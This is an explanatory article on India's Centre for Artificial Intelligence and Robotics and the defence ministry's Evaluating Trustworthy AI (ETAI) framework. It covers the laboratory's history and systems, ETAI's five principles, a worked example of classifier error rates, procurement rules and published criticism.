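# CAIR and India's Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI) framework for defence

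## CAIR's history and work, and the laboratory that wrote ETAI

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR) is a military research laboratory in Bengaluru, in southern India. It develops command software, secure communications and AI systems for the Indian armed forces. Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) consists of a Framework and a set of Guidelines for judging whether a military AI system is trustworthy and for building ones that are. Indian defence officials launched it in October 2024. The general who launched ETAI credited it to the Scientific Analysis Group, a laboratory in Delhi that works mainly on cryptography and information security, although people often link it to CAIR.

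Both laboratories belong to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the research arm of India's Ministry of Defence. DRDO designs weapons and equipment for the army, navy and air force, and state-owned or private companies often manufacture them. Its laboratories work on subjects including missiles, underwater acoustics and combat rations.

### From robotics to battlefield networks

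DRDO founded CAIR in October 1986 under Arogyaswami Paulraj, a naval commodore and engineer who later became known at Stanford University for work on multi-antenna wireless. According to DRDO's history of the laboratory, its early research fields were AI, robotics, cognition and control systems. Control engineering keeps a machine, such as an aircraft or a robot arm, doing what its operator intends despite disturbances. Paulraj left in June 1988. M. Vidyasagar, a control theorist, became director a year later and stayed until March 2000, much longer than any other director.

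CAIR's work changed in November 2000, when DRDO merged into it several research groups from the Electronics and Radar Development Establishment (LRDE), DRDO's radar laboratory, also in Bengaluru. Some of these groups worked on command, control, communication and intelligence systems, the equipment and software commanders use to collect reports, follow their units and send orders. Others worked on military networks and on communication secrecy, or keeping an enemy from reading messages. DRDO considers the merger the point at which CAIR became a leading laboratory for defence information and communication technology in general. CAIR kept its name, which is now slightly misleading because much of what it delivers is maps, networks and secure communications.

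Until 2006, CAIR's staff worked at several sites around the city. They now share a 15-acre campus with four main buildings, one of which is the Secure Systems Block. DRDO says CAIR employs a little over 349 people, more than 188 of them scientists. Online accounts of who runs CAIR are out of date. Some name Upendra Kumar Singh and others name Subrata Rakshit, but DRDO (2024) listed both in its November newsletter as directors general with responsibilities elsewhere in the organisation.

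DRDO's charter for CAIR gives the laboratory five duties. Its scientists must keep up with basic research in fields such as AI, perception and unmanned systems, and adapt that research for military use. They also design tactical command systems and the security around them, deliver the results to the armed forces and other government agencies, and transfer technology to Indian industry. The duty to adapt research has the most bearing on ETAI. It requires CAIR to make a technology dependable enough for a mission, allow for limited resources and difficult surroundings, and keep it secure "in the presence of adversaries". For example, an image classifier that performs well on a university server may have to run on a small computer in a vehicle, over a poor radio link, while somebody tries to deceive it.

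The charter page's contact list gives Singh as director, a post Singh left in July 2021, so the wording is probably older than ETAI. CAIR's charter already covered reliability and resistance to attack. That overlap with ETAI may be one reason people assume CAIR wrote the framework.

DRDO has also published a looser statement of CAIR's aims and working principles. The aims include more autonomy for unmanned systems and "driving the national debate" on technology policy where national security depends on it. One of the principles is that failure is not catastrophic, because a failed attempt narrows the search for something that works. That principle is sensible for research but not for deciding whether a finished system should go to the armed forces, which calls for a separate standard.

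### What CAIR builds

CAIR's best-documented AI work is for the Indian Navy. The Trigun system goes back to 1996, when Lieutenant Commander B.S. Ahluwalia, who was in charge of naval missile boats, created a sensor grid program named Sangharsh. The navy later developed Sangharsh into Trigun for use across the fleet. Development sped up after the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, in which the gunmen came by sea.

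Trigun takes in data from coastal surveillance radars, civilian radars and space-based systems that identify ships. Designated nodes combine the data and assess possible threats in real time, and satellites relay the results to Indian warships, submarines and aircraft. A ship's crew can then see which merchant vessels, warships, submarines and aircraft are near their area of operation. The coast guard, customs, port authorities and intelligence services can get access when they need it.

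CAIR worked with the navy on Trigun's data analytics and AI. In a phase that ended in March 2020, the developers demonstrated that the system could identify changes and forecast responses. In December 2020, Trigun began filtering more than 20 years of data on the movements of ships, submarines and aircraft. Software can learn from such a long record what ordinary traffic looks like, and so what is out of place.

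CAIR and the navy jointly developed a related system, the Indian Maritime Situational Awareness System (IMSAS). The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, unveiled it on 18 December 2020, and state-owned Bharat Electronics is responsible for putting it into service. IMSAS assembles a worldwide picture of the situation at sea, adds tools for planning and analysis, and sends the picture from naval headquarters to every warship at sea, so commanders ashore and captains afloat work from the same map. If software behind such a picture mistakes a fishing boat for a threat, or misses a real one, the error reaches everybody who relies on it. This is one reason a navy would want an agreed way of testing AI before trusting it.

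INDIGIS is more widely used. It is a geographic information system, software that stores, displays and analyses data by location. When CAIR obtained approval for the work in 2007, the forces' command systems relied on commercial mapping products with expensive and restrictive licences. These products used their own data formats instead of Indian military standards, and they ran mainly on Microsoft Windows and Intel hardware, which raised worries about security and dependence on foreign suppliers. INDIGIS runs on Linux, Windows and Android. It takes in positions and readings from satellite navigation, inertial navigation (which works out a position from the vehicle's own motion), radar, laser ranging, sonar and drones. Its core contains 136 functions for military users, and engineers can build it into other equipment through more than 500 programming interfaces.

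Equipment as varied as IMSAS, the Arjun tank, the Akash-NG air-defence missile and DRDO's airborne early-warning aircraft uses INDIGIS. DRDO transferred the technology to Bharat Electronics in 2018 and to MicroGenesis Techsoft, a private firm in Bengaluru, in 2022. Because so many systems share INDIGIS, a fault in it could affect many of them. INDIGIS is not an AI system in any strong sense, but AI components will have the same problem if the forces reuse them in the same way.

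NETRA, short for Network Traffic Analysis, is the CAIR product that has worried civilians. It intercepts online communications such as emails, messages and posts, searches them for chosen words, and sends what it flags to security agencies. This raises a privacy objection because the software has to scan a great many messages from people nobody suspects of anything to find the few that matter. False alarms are also a concern, since a word like "bomb" is common in jokes and film reviews. In 2020 two campaigning groups, the Centre for Public Interest Litigation and the Software Freedom Law Centre, asked the Delhi High Court to stop NETRA and two other surveillance programmes, arguing that bulk monitoring without adequate oversight violated the right to privacy.

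CAIR also receives technology from outside. On 18 October 2024, the day after the ETAI launch, DRDO held a workshop with industry in New Delhi, where companies handed over products they had developed with money from its Technology Development Fund. The fund pays up to 90 per cent of a project's cost, to a limit of 500 million rupees. According to the same DRDO newsletter, three of the products went to CAIR, including an autonomous drone from NewSpace Research and Technology that searches the inside of a building and reports what it finds, and a simulator from Combat Robotics India for unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air.

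The third is called "Data Assessment Active Learning and Believability for Visual Data". The newsletter gives no description beyond the title and does not make clear who built it. Active learning is a standard technique in which a model selects the unlabelled examples it would learn most from, so that people can focus on labelling those. In work on data quality, believability is the degree to which users can accept data as true. The tool therefore probably helps engineers decide which images are fit to train or test a vision system. If so, it addresses the same sort of problem as ETAI, but before there is a model to evaluate. DRDO did not connect the tool to ETAI.

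There is little public news of CAIR projects from 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence about how busy the laboratory is, because its charter commits it to keeping project information confidential in the spirit of the Official Secrets Act.

CAIR is easy to confuse with the DRDO Young Scientist Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (DYSL-AI), a separate laboratory also in Bengaluru. Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated it in January 2020 as one of five small laboratories, each with its own subject, where everyone, including the director, must be under 35. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, lists CAIR and DYSL-AI separately among the DRDO bodies that work on critical technologies.

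### The launch of ETAI

General Anil Chauhan and Samir V. Kamat launched the ETAI Framework and Guidelines in New Delhi on 17 October 2024. Chauhan was Chief of Defence Staff, India's most senior serving military officer, and coordinated the three services. Kamat chaired DRDO. The public account of the event is a one-page government release, which DRDO (2024) reprinted in its press digest.

Chauhan told the audience that recent conflicts had shown AI to be revolutionising warfare and that trustworthy AI was urgently needed. Chauhan said it was essential that these systems work as intended and withstand attacks from adversaries. The second requirement is more specific to the military, because a civilian buyer of AI worries mostly about accidents and misuse, while an army has to expect a capable opponent who studies the system to make it fail. Kamat said reliability and robustness were no longer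 optional, because mission failures and unintended consequences had to be prevented.

The third speaker was Suma Varughese, the DRDO director general responsible for microelectronics, computing and cyber systems. Varughese described ETAI as a risk-based assessment framework that was developed for defence but applies equally well to other sectors. Varughese said DRDO would play a key role in putting it into practice and would give whatever support it needed. The Framework rests on five principles, including reliability and privacy, and the Guidelines describe how developers can meet its criteria.

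According to the release, Chauhan congratulated the Scientific Analysis Group for developing the ETAI Framework and praised its efforts to make defence AI more trustworthy. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, gives the same credit, but its text is a near copy of the release and so doesn't independently confirm it. Gowri describes the launch without naming the laboratory that wrote the framework. No document found so far shows that CAIR helped write ETAI.

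Varughese's job helps to explain the confusion. DRDO's *Micro Electronic Devices, Computational Systems & Cyber Security (MCC)* lists CAIR, the Scientific Analysis Group and DYSL-AI as separate laboratories in one cluster, under one director general. An outsider who hears that DRDO's computing cluster has produced an AI framework will naturally think of the laboratory with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. CAIR scientists may well have commented on drafts, since the laboratories share a cluster, but this is a guess. Chauhan's congratulations were for the Framework, and the release does not name whoever wrote the Guidelines.

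### The Scientific Analysis Group

The Scientific Analysis Group, at Metcalfe House in Delhi, works on cryptology (the study of making and breaking codes) and information security. Its stated vision, in DRDO's *Scientific Analysis Group (SAG)*, is to become the world's finest laboratory in that field. Part of its mission is to examine whether other people's products are secure. The group uses mathematics, computer science and electronics to develop tools for analysing security and IT products. It writes both general and system-specific analytical algorithms, and maintains facilities for probing electronic hardware and for examining communication signals and protocols, the rules by which devices exchange data.

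The group's public description of itself contains little about AI. DRDO's *Walk-in Interview for Selection of Eleven (11) Junior Research Fellows*, a notice for interviews on 5 August 2026, offers ten places at the group and one at a sister laboratory. The fellows will work on cryptology. Applicants must be graduates in mathematics, computing, electronics or physics, preferably with some knowledge of cryptology, programming, embedded systems or quantum physics. The notice does not mention AI or machine learning, nearly two years after the launch of ETAI. A single recruitment notice is weak evidence, and the group may have an AI evaluation team that it does not advertise.

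DRDO has not publicly explained why it gave the work to cryptologists, but there is a reasonable case for the choice. People who test codes for a living assume that an intelligent enemy will look for the weakest point, and they do not accept a designer's assurance that a product is safe. Both habits suit the danger that Chauhan stressed at the launch. Keeping the examiners separate from the builders also has some value. CAIR develops AI systems for the forces, so if it had written the framework, it would have been setting the standard for its own products. The separation is only partial, since both laboratories answer to the same director general.

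Skill in breaking ciphers is of limited help with other parts of trustworthiness, such as whether an operator can understand a system's output or whether a model treats different groups of people fairly. For those questions, the group would have needed to learn from other fields or bring in outside specialists, and DRDO has not said whether it did.

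## What the ETAI framework asks of a military AI system

According to the launch release that DRDO reprinted, the ETAI Framework rests on five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It also sets criteria for evaluating an AI system. The Guidelines give specific measures for the AI pipeline, from data collection through training and testing to deployment and monitoring. DRDO offers both documents to developers and evaluators.

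A principle is a quality that a system should have. A criterion is a way to check for that quality, and a measure is a step engineers take so that the system meets the criterion. For reliability, a criterion might limit the share of targets that a detector may miss, and a measure might be to collect training images in every season. Both examples are invented, because DRDO has not published any of its actual criteria or measures.

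At the launch, Suma Varughese called ETAI a risk-based framework. In such a framework, the evaluation gets stricter as the harm from a failure grows. Software that predicts how many tyres a depot will need could go into service after modest testing, since a wrong forecast would only cost some money and cause a delay, but software that picks out targets for a missile would need far more testing.

Varughese said that ETAI, including its criteria, suits other sectors equally well, which is slight evidence of what the criteria contain. If they suit a bank or a hospital as well as an artillery regiment, they probably cover testing, data and documentation and include little about when a soldier may open fire.

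### What DRDO has not published

More than two years after the launch, neither document appears to be public in full. Even specialists seem to rely on the release. Gowri, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, describes ETAI citing only IndiaAI's summary of the release. The law firm JSA, which wrongly expands the acronym as "Evaluating Trustworthiness in AI", concedes that the five principles may appear abstract.

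Outsiders therefore do not know the criteria, the scores a system has to reach, how many levels of risk ETAI has, or who decides which level a system belongs to. They also do not know whether the developer, the Scientific Analysis Group, the service that will use the system, or somebody else signs off on it. Nor do they know whether evaluators must test a system again after its developers retrain it, although a model that learns from new data can lose abilities it had when it passed.

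How demanding ETAI is depends on these details. Two armies could both require "reliability", yet one could accept a detector that misses a fifth of its targets while the other rejects it.

Officials have been inconsistent about whether the framework is finished. India's *UNSG Submission*, a statement of its views on military AI for the UN Secretary-General, lists the same five principles but says India "is developing" the framework. India wrote it after the UN General Assembly asked for such views in December 2024, two months after the launch. By October 2026 the wording had changed. Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that India "has developed" a framework whose principles include reliability, safety and transparency, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).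 The most likely explanation is loose drafting by diplomats. DRDO may also have kept revising the criteria after the launch, in which case the version that General Chauhan unveiled is not the current one.

### The principles in military use

The release does not define the five principles. The explanations below follow ordinary usage in AI engineering and are not ETAI's text.

A reliable system performs consistently in the conditions its developers built it for, while a robust one keeps performing when those conditions change. A vehicle detector trained on images from the Rajasthan desert could be very reliable there and still do badly over snow in Ladakh, where the background is white and vehicles leave different tracks. Testing it only on more desert images would not reveal this weakness.

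Safety concerns harm from accidents and malfunctions, while security concerns harm from deliberate attacks. A drone should have a safe default when its radio link drops, such as returning to base. It should also withstand adversarial attacks, which alter a system's data or inputs to make it fail. An enemy might paint a truck with a pattern that causes detection errors, or slip mislabelled pictures into the training data months earlier. Tampering with the training data is harder to notice because the system works normally until it encounters whatever the attacker trained it to ignore.

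In defence, transparency about an AI system is for evaluators, operators, commanders and, after an accident, investigators. They need to know how the system behaves in general, including where it tends to fail, and why it produced a particular result. An army that published this information, as a civilian agency might, would be helping its enemies.

Fairness applies most directly to armies as employers, for example when they use software to rank candidates for promotion. It also applies to civilians. If face recognition at a checkpoint makes more mistakes with one community than with others, soldiers will wrongly detain more people from that community. Fairness does not require a system to treat enemy and civilian vehicles alike.

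Privacy could cover soldiers' medical records and the images of bystanders that surveillance systems collect. Protecting bystanders' data would be much more demanding, because it would affect products such as CAIR's NETRA, which scans ordinary people's messages. DRDO has not said which kind of data it had in mind.

The principles can also conflict. A detailed explanation of how a detector recognises tanks makes it more transparent to its operators, but also more vulnerable if the enemy obtains the explanation. Collecting more footage of streets and markets may make a system more robust but reduce the privacy of the people filmed. To be usable, the criteria would have to specify which principle takes priority, or at least who decides.

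### What measures in the pipeline can look like

The ETAI Guidelines might take a form similar to the self-assessment guide in *Responsible AI* (2021), a civilian document from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. The guide is for people who build, buy or operate AI systems. For each stage of a project, it pairs questions with remedies, much as ETAI pairs criteria with measures.

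According to the guide, before collecting any data the project team should assess how much harm the system could do. For this, it suggests a committee that includes sector experts and social scientists. The team should also record who has the right to change the system during development, at launch and afterwards. It should check that the data it gathers reflect real conditions, and look for skews. When people label the data, the team should test how much the labellers differ, and it may record a kappa score, which measures how far they agree beyond chance.

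The team then chooses a model. When users need explanations, it should use an explainable model if one is accurate enough. If none is, it should document another way of explaining the system's decisions.

Most of this would carry over to a military project with little change. For example, labellers can disagree about whether a blurred shape is a rocket launcher or a timber lorry, and a model trained on their guesses will reproduce the inconsistency. But a checklist of this kind only shows whether a team did something. A team can do everything on the list and still produce a poor system, so evaluators also need measured test results.

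### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a drone photographs 1,000 vehicles on a road, 20 of which are hostile, and a classifier raises an alarm for each one it labels hostile. The classifier detects 95 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980. It therefore raises 19 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 28 per cent of its alarms are correct.

Because hostile vehicles are rare, a small error rate among the 980 harmless vehicles produces more alarms than a high success rate among the 20 hostile ones. This surprises many people, since "95 per cent" sounds like a system that is nearly always correct. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile, the same classifier would raise 190 true alarms and 40 false ones, and 83 per cent of its alarms would be right.

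Now suppose the enemy starts using camouflage, and detection falls from 95 to 60 per cent while the false alarms stay the same.

| | Hostile vehicles found | Hostile vehicles missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | All vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% | 95% |
| Camouflage | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% | 94% |

The last column shows why overall accuracy can mislead. It hardly changes when camouflage lets eight hostile vehicles through instead of one, and a classifier that never raised an alarm would still score 98 per cent. An evaluator would learn almost nothing about reliability from overall accuracy, so the choice of measurement matters as much as the pass mark.

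The first row tests reliability. The second tests robustness and also security, because the enemy uses camouflage on purpose. Transparency depends on what the operator sees. A red box around a truck makes the detection look certain, so the operator is more likely to check it if the display also shows that roughly one alarm in four is right.

Checking for fairness requires breaking down the 49 false alarms by type of vehicle. Suppose 100 of the harmless vehicles are water tankers, and 30 of the false alarms fall on them. The error rate is then 30 per cent for tankers and about 2 per cent for everything else, so the danger falls mainly on tanker drivers and the villages they supply. The average of 5 per cent does not show this difference. Privacy matters because 980 of the 1,000 vehicles in the drone's files have nothing to do with the enemy, and somebody has to decide how long to keep the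 pictures.

Even after settling all of this, an evaluator might not know what anyone is permitted to do in response to an alarm. A 28 per cent chance of being right is enough to justify sending a second drone for a closer look, but not nearly enough to justify firing. If a second sensor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 18 of the 19 true alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones, so about 88 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be right. Independence is a strong assumption, since camouflage that hides a target from one camera may well hide it from another.

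Even at 88 per cent, roughly one confirmed alarm in eight is a mistake. None of the five principles obviously determines whether a lieutenant has the authority to order a strike on that basis, or must first ask a colonel or wait for a person to see the vehicle.

### Comparison with India's civilian principles

India had civilian principles for AI before ETAI and has issued new ones since. NITI Aayog recommended seven in February 2021, drawing them from the rights in India's constitution. The current list is in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a drafting committee that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up in July 2025. The committee adapted its seven principles, which it calls sutras, from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The table matches the headings by subject, sometimes loosely.

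| ETAI (2024) | NITI Aayog (2021) | *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Safety and reliability | Safety, resilience and sustainability |
| Safety and security | Safety and reliability; privacy and security | Safety, resilience and sustainability |
| Transparency | Transparency | Understandable by design |
| Fairness | Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and equity |
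| Privacy | Privacy and security | No heading |
| No heading | Accountability | Accountability |
| No heading | Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | People first |
| No heading | No heading | Trust is the foundation; innovation over restraint |

All five of ETAI's principles have a counterpart in NITI Aayog's 2021 list, so DRDO did not invent a separate set of values for the military. ETAI differs in emphasis. Its first heading includes robustness, and Chauhan spoke about attackers at the launch, while NITI Aayog was more concerned with citizens who might lose a benefit or a job because of their caste, religion or sex.

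Other things being equal, the 2025 committee also wants responsible innovation to take priority over "cautionary restraint", a priority that would be awkward for weapons. ETAI has no heading for this, although its criteria may strike a similar balance through the levels of risk. The committee listed an India-specific framework for assessing AI risks among the remaining tasks, a year after Varughese had said ETAI's criteria would suit other sectors.

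### Accountability

The most important difference is accountability, which is in both civilian lists but not among ETAI's five headings. NITI Aayog holds everyone involved in designing, developing or deploying a system responsible for their own actions. They should assess the system's likely effects, arrange audits and give people it harms a way to complain. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* base each party's responsibility on its function, the risk of harm and the care expected of it.

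ETAI has no separate heading for human control. Under "People First", the 2025 committee wrote that humans should, as far as possible, have "final control" over AI systems. PIB's later official explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), instead uses "meaningful control", which is vaguer about who makes the final decision.

ETAI has no heading for accountability, but its unpublished criteria could cover it under transparency, for instance by requiring logs that show who approved a system and who acted on its output. NITI Aayog gave accountability as one reason for keeping such records. Similarly, the 2025 list has no heading for privacy, yet the government deals with privacy at length through its data protection law.

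The omission also has an innocent explanation. An evaluator can test a classifier for robustness or bias, but accountability belongs to people and organisations, and an army already has a chain of command that assigns responsibility for orders. India's diplomats also treat evaluation and accountability separately. India told the Secretary-General that human judgement and oversight are essential in military AI, but in a different paragraph from the one on ETAI. According to NDTV, India said at a UN session in 2026 that human accountability must remain central to decisions about military AI.

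However, the chain of command does not settle who is responsible in every case. Suppose an officer orders a strike on one of the falsely flagged water tankers. The developer met the limit on false alarms, the evaluator ran the required tests, and the officer followed the procedure for a confirmed alarm. The officer's order can be reviewed under military law, but the fault may lie in the limit, or in a decision to use the classifier on a road where hostile vehicles were rare. Somebody has to be responsible for those choices before the drone flies, and the published parts of ETAI do not specify who.

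## ETAI's force within Indian defence, and its critics

DRDO has not said publicly whether the armed forces must use ETAI. Varughese promised that DRDO would play a key role in implementation, and DRDO can presumably make its own laboratories follow the framework, but it cannot make the army reject a product that fails. The Ministry of Defence would have to write ETAI into its purchasing rules or individual contracts, or the services would have to order its use. No tender, contract or order requiring ETAI appears to be public.

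### From requirement to contract

Two defence ministry bodies guide military AI projects, such as software that finds vehicles in drone footage. Both grew out of a task force that the Department of Defence Production set up in March 2018 under N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the Tata Sons conglomerate. According to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*, the task force reported that June and recommended a high-level Defence AI Council (DAIC), a Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) and an office to manage data. The defence minister chairs the council, which gives the forces guidance on AI. The agency helps defence organisations adopt AI and answers to the Secretary for Defence Production, according to India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*.

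The council looks like the natural body to make ETAI compulsory, because its chairman outranks everyone who spoke at the launch. The agency is less well placed because it belongs to the production side of the ministry, while the head of DRDO is also secretary of a separate department for research (The Week, *Defence ops to get smarter*, 2024). Gowri describes the council, the agency and ETAI but does not report that either body has decided to adopt the framework.

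The forces had also acquired a good deal of AI before ETAI existed. Manoj Joshi of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, notes that the defence minister launched 75 products at an AI symposium in 2022 and that the army acquired an offensive drone swarm in February 2023. DRDO has not said whether ETAI applies to systems already in service. Evaluating them could be difficult because their developers may not have kept records of where the training data came from.

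The army's request would also concern Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), the joint staff of the three services. The Defence Acquisition Procedure of 2020, the ministry's rulebook for major purchases, requires HQ IDS to look for ways to include AI in military platforms, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Bharat for AI* (2026). HQ IDS also worked with DRDO, industry and universities on a 2025 roadmap of the technology the forces will want over the next 15 years, which includes uses for AI.

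This early stage matters for evaluation because the forces can still set testable requirements. They could specify what share of vehicles the software must find over snow and how many false alarms they will accept. If they ask only for "AI-enabled detection", an evaluator will later have little to test the software against. But a duty to find places for AI doesn't require anyone to check that the AI is trustworthy.

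The purchase would probably fall under Chapter VIII of the Acquisition Procedure, which covers software-heavy programmes. Gowri quotes it as including projects with "AI output as the main deliverable". The version Gowri describes dates from April 2024, six months before ETAI was launched, so it could hardly have required compliance with ETAI. Vehicle-finding software clearly fits the quoted description, but the main deliverable of a missile that uses AI to recognise its target is the missile, so the ministry might buy it under another chapter. A rule that required ETAI compliance only under Chapter VIII could therefore miss some of the most dangerous systems.

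The ministry had a chance to settle the matter in February 2026, when it published a draft of a new acquisition procedure. The draft will replace the 2020 rules once the ministry approves it, according to Aviation Defence Universe's *Inviting comments on the draft Defence Acquisition Procedure DAP 2026* (2026). Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas found that the draft adds no explicit requirements for AI trust and safety, but the final text may differ.

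The draft does emphasise speed. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the draft gives AI as one reason for faster purchases and upgrades, and that it changes the process for trials and quality assurance. It also proposes "spiral" designing, in which the forces take an early version of a product and improve it in rounds. This suits software that would otherwise be out of date on delivery. It also makes repeated evaluation more important, because each round may bring a retrained model.

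A technical standard could also make ETAI binding, since a buyer can cite a standard in any contract. The ministry's Directorate of Standardisation sets common standards for the armed forces and adopts civilian ones from the Bureau of Indian Standards, which takes part in the international committee on AI standards. Gowri does not report that either body has turned ETAI into a standard. That would be awkward while the criteria remain unpublished, because suppliers need to see a standard to design to it. Large state-owned firms could perhaps get the text through official channels, but a start-up entering defence work through iDEX, the ministry's innovation scheme, would need it before deciding whether to bid.

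### Testing and use

DRDO's own laboratories are the most likely place to find ETAI in use, because DRDO already had internal rules of this kind. Before ETAI's launch, Ajay Bhatt, then a junior defence minister, told the upper house of parliament that DRDO had issued an AI framework and guidelines for its projects, and that every DRDO laboratory that builds complete systems had started an AI technology group. It is unclear whether ETAI replaces those earlier guidelines or whether projects might have to follow both.

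The best recent evidence is a speech by Chandrika Kaushik, a DRDO director general, at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Kaushik said DRDO had developed two frameworks, according to ANI's *DRDO Chief Urges Indigenous AI for Defence, Warns Against Foreign Dependence* (2026). One was ETAI, which Kaushik described as a way to build resilience into AI systems. The other gives developers guidelines for verifying and validating AI. In engineering, verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what its users need. The detector trained only on desert images could pass verification but fail validation.

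The second framework may be a separate document, or Kaushik may have meant the ETAI Guidelines. Either way, the remarks show that a senior DRDO official still regarded ETAI as current 16 months after its launch. Kaushik did not name any system that had passed or failed it.

Kaushik also said DRDO was adding AI to almost every product that has data to analyse. If each one needs an ETAI evaluation, somebody has to employ many evaluators. Risk-based assessment would reduce the work by letting low-risk products through quickly, but it requires that someone other than the developers assign the risk levels, because a team that is behind schedule has a reason to call its product low-risk.

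The ministry is willing to impose firmer technical requirements on suppliers when it considers them important enough, as it has for cybersecurity. Its 2019 cybersecurity policy requires every defence organisation to appoint a chief information security officer. Licensed defence manufacturers must install intrusion detection, isolate sensitive networks from the internet and connect to a ministry centre that watches for attacks in real time. The security manual for these manufacturers also covers the secure configuration of AI systems, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas.

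These rules protect the computers a model runs on. They would not reveal that a vehicle detector keeps mistaking water tankers for hostile trucks, since that can happen even on a fully secure network.

Aviation equipment has long needed certification before it can fly, and at least one Indian institution, the military think tank USI of India, wants to extend this requirement to AI. Its study *Certification of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* proposes a certification process for civil and military flying, with templates for showing compliance, performance indicators and a roadmap from 2025 to 2035. Such certification would let evaluators keep a system out of service, a power that nobody has publicly given them under ETAI.

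The ETAI Guidelines cover monitoring after deployment, but the public record does not identify anyone who must collect failure reports or withdraw a system that gets worse. Gowri recommends repeated assessment after deployment, so that situations missing from the original data can be fed into the system. Gowri also recommends that the forces increase autonomy in stages. People would first check a system's outputs, then supervise it and intervene when necessary, and finally let it work with minimal involvement. ETAI could serve as a test for moving from one stage to the next, although DRDO has not described it that way.

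### The Sarvam agreement

On 27 October 2026, Sarvam, an Indian company that builds large AI models, announced an agreement with HQ IDS. Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) describes it as an umbrella framework for AI projects across the three services and their joint organisations. This framework sets general terms under which the parties can start projects, whereas ETAI is a method of evaluation. The agreement runs for five years, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026).

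Sarvam will build, deploy and maintain applications for operations, training and decision support through Chanakya, its separate defence division. All three services will share foundation models (large general-purpose models that engineers adapt to particular tasks), infrastructure for AI agents, and systems for analysing maps and images. The areas of focus include target acquisition and the "sensor-to-shooter loop", the chain of steps from detecting a target to firing at it. An evaluation would need to be strictest for these uses.

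Business Standard and Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Signs MoU With HQ IDS To Develop Indigenous AI Systems* (2026) both report that humans will keep oversight of operational decisions, but neither mentions ETAI. HQ IDS said its partnership with Sarvam AI would focus on "secure, sovereign and scalable" AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026).

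This is only weak evidence that ETAI does not apply. Agreements like this usually leave testing to later contracts, and the two accounts follow Sarvam's announcement closely. Still, if ETAI were a normal condition of selling AI to the Indian forces, Sarvam would have had good reason to advertise that its products would meet it.

Sharing models across the services makes the question more pressing. Suppose one application uses a Sarvam model to summarise maintenance manuals and another uses the same model to summarise sensor reports for an officer choosing targets. Under a risk-based framework, the second application needs much stricter evaluation, and success in the first reveals little about it. If Sarvam retrains the model, both applications change at once. But sharing could also reduce the work of evaluation. Free Press Journal reports that lessons from one service's projects can inform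 the next, and test results could do the same if everybody recorded them in a common form, which ETAI could sensibly provide.

AI systems still need evaluation when humans oversee them. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas warns that language models can produce plausible but false intelligence assessments, and that people tend to accept a machine's output without applying their own judgement. An officer who receives a fluent summary without the underlying images and reports can approve or reject a strike but has no good way to check the summary.

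Using an Indian model does not help much either. Kaushik argued in February that India could not risk depending on foreign models in defence and had to be sure that whatever it adopted was trustworthy. A domestic model does reduce the danger that a foreign supplier will tamper with it or cut off access, but it may be no better than a foreign one at recognising a camouflaged truck.

### Praise for ETAI

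The Centre for Land Warfare Studies (CLAWS), a think tank close to the army, published an article calling ETAI "notably ahead" of equivalent arrangements in the United States and China. CLAWS bases this on the requirement that AI applications be reliable, safe, secure, transparent and fair. That is weak support for a ranking, because a list of qualities doesn't show how strictly anyone tests for them or what happens to a system that lacks them.

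Vaibhav Chhimpa, who used to work with India's Department of Science and Technology, makes stronger claims in *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Arms Race in South Asia*, an opinion article in Global Security Review. Chhimpa writes that ETAI "enforces" its principles and requires continuous validation against changing threats, but cites no official document for either claim, and DRDO's public statements do not support them. The article also praises ETAI while describing a September 2024 UN meeting as upcoming, although the framework was not launched until the month after that meeting.

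Zain Pandit and Aanand Kishore, lawyers at JSA, are more measured. In Hindustan Times, they welcome ETAI as an effort to make India's military use of AI principled as well as advanced. They also want India to strengthen its domestic structures and borrow good practices from abroad so that it can lead other Global South countries on the subject. A voluntary framework can be useful because it gives engineers and officers a shared vocabulary before anyone is ready to write binding rules.

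### The case for firmer rules

Gowri credits India with setting up institutions and principles for defence AI, but finds that it lacks explicit, enforceable rules. The system relies on organisations' internal practices, and those that ignore the principles face no legal penalty. Gowri adds that India has less money and fewer skilled people for this work than some other countries.

The best reply to Gowri's criticism is that armies rarely need a statute to control their equipment. A service can refuse to accept a product, and a commander can forbid its use, which may matter more to a supplier than a fine. Internal orders can be strict without being public, and some may already mention ETAI. However, a refusal is dependable only if the contract or the trial includes the ETAI criteria. Otherwise, an evaluator who objects to a product that generals want quickly has no requirement to cite. Gowri's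 criticism therefore holds for everything public, but it would be much weaker if the ministry put ETAI into the Acquisition Procedure.

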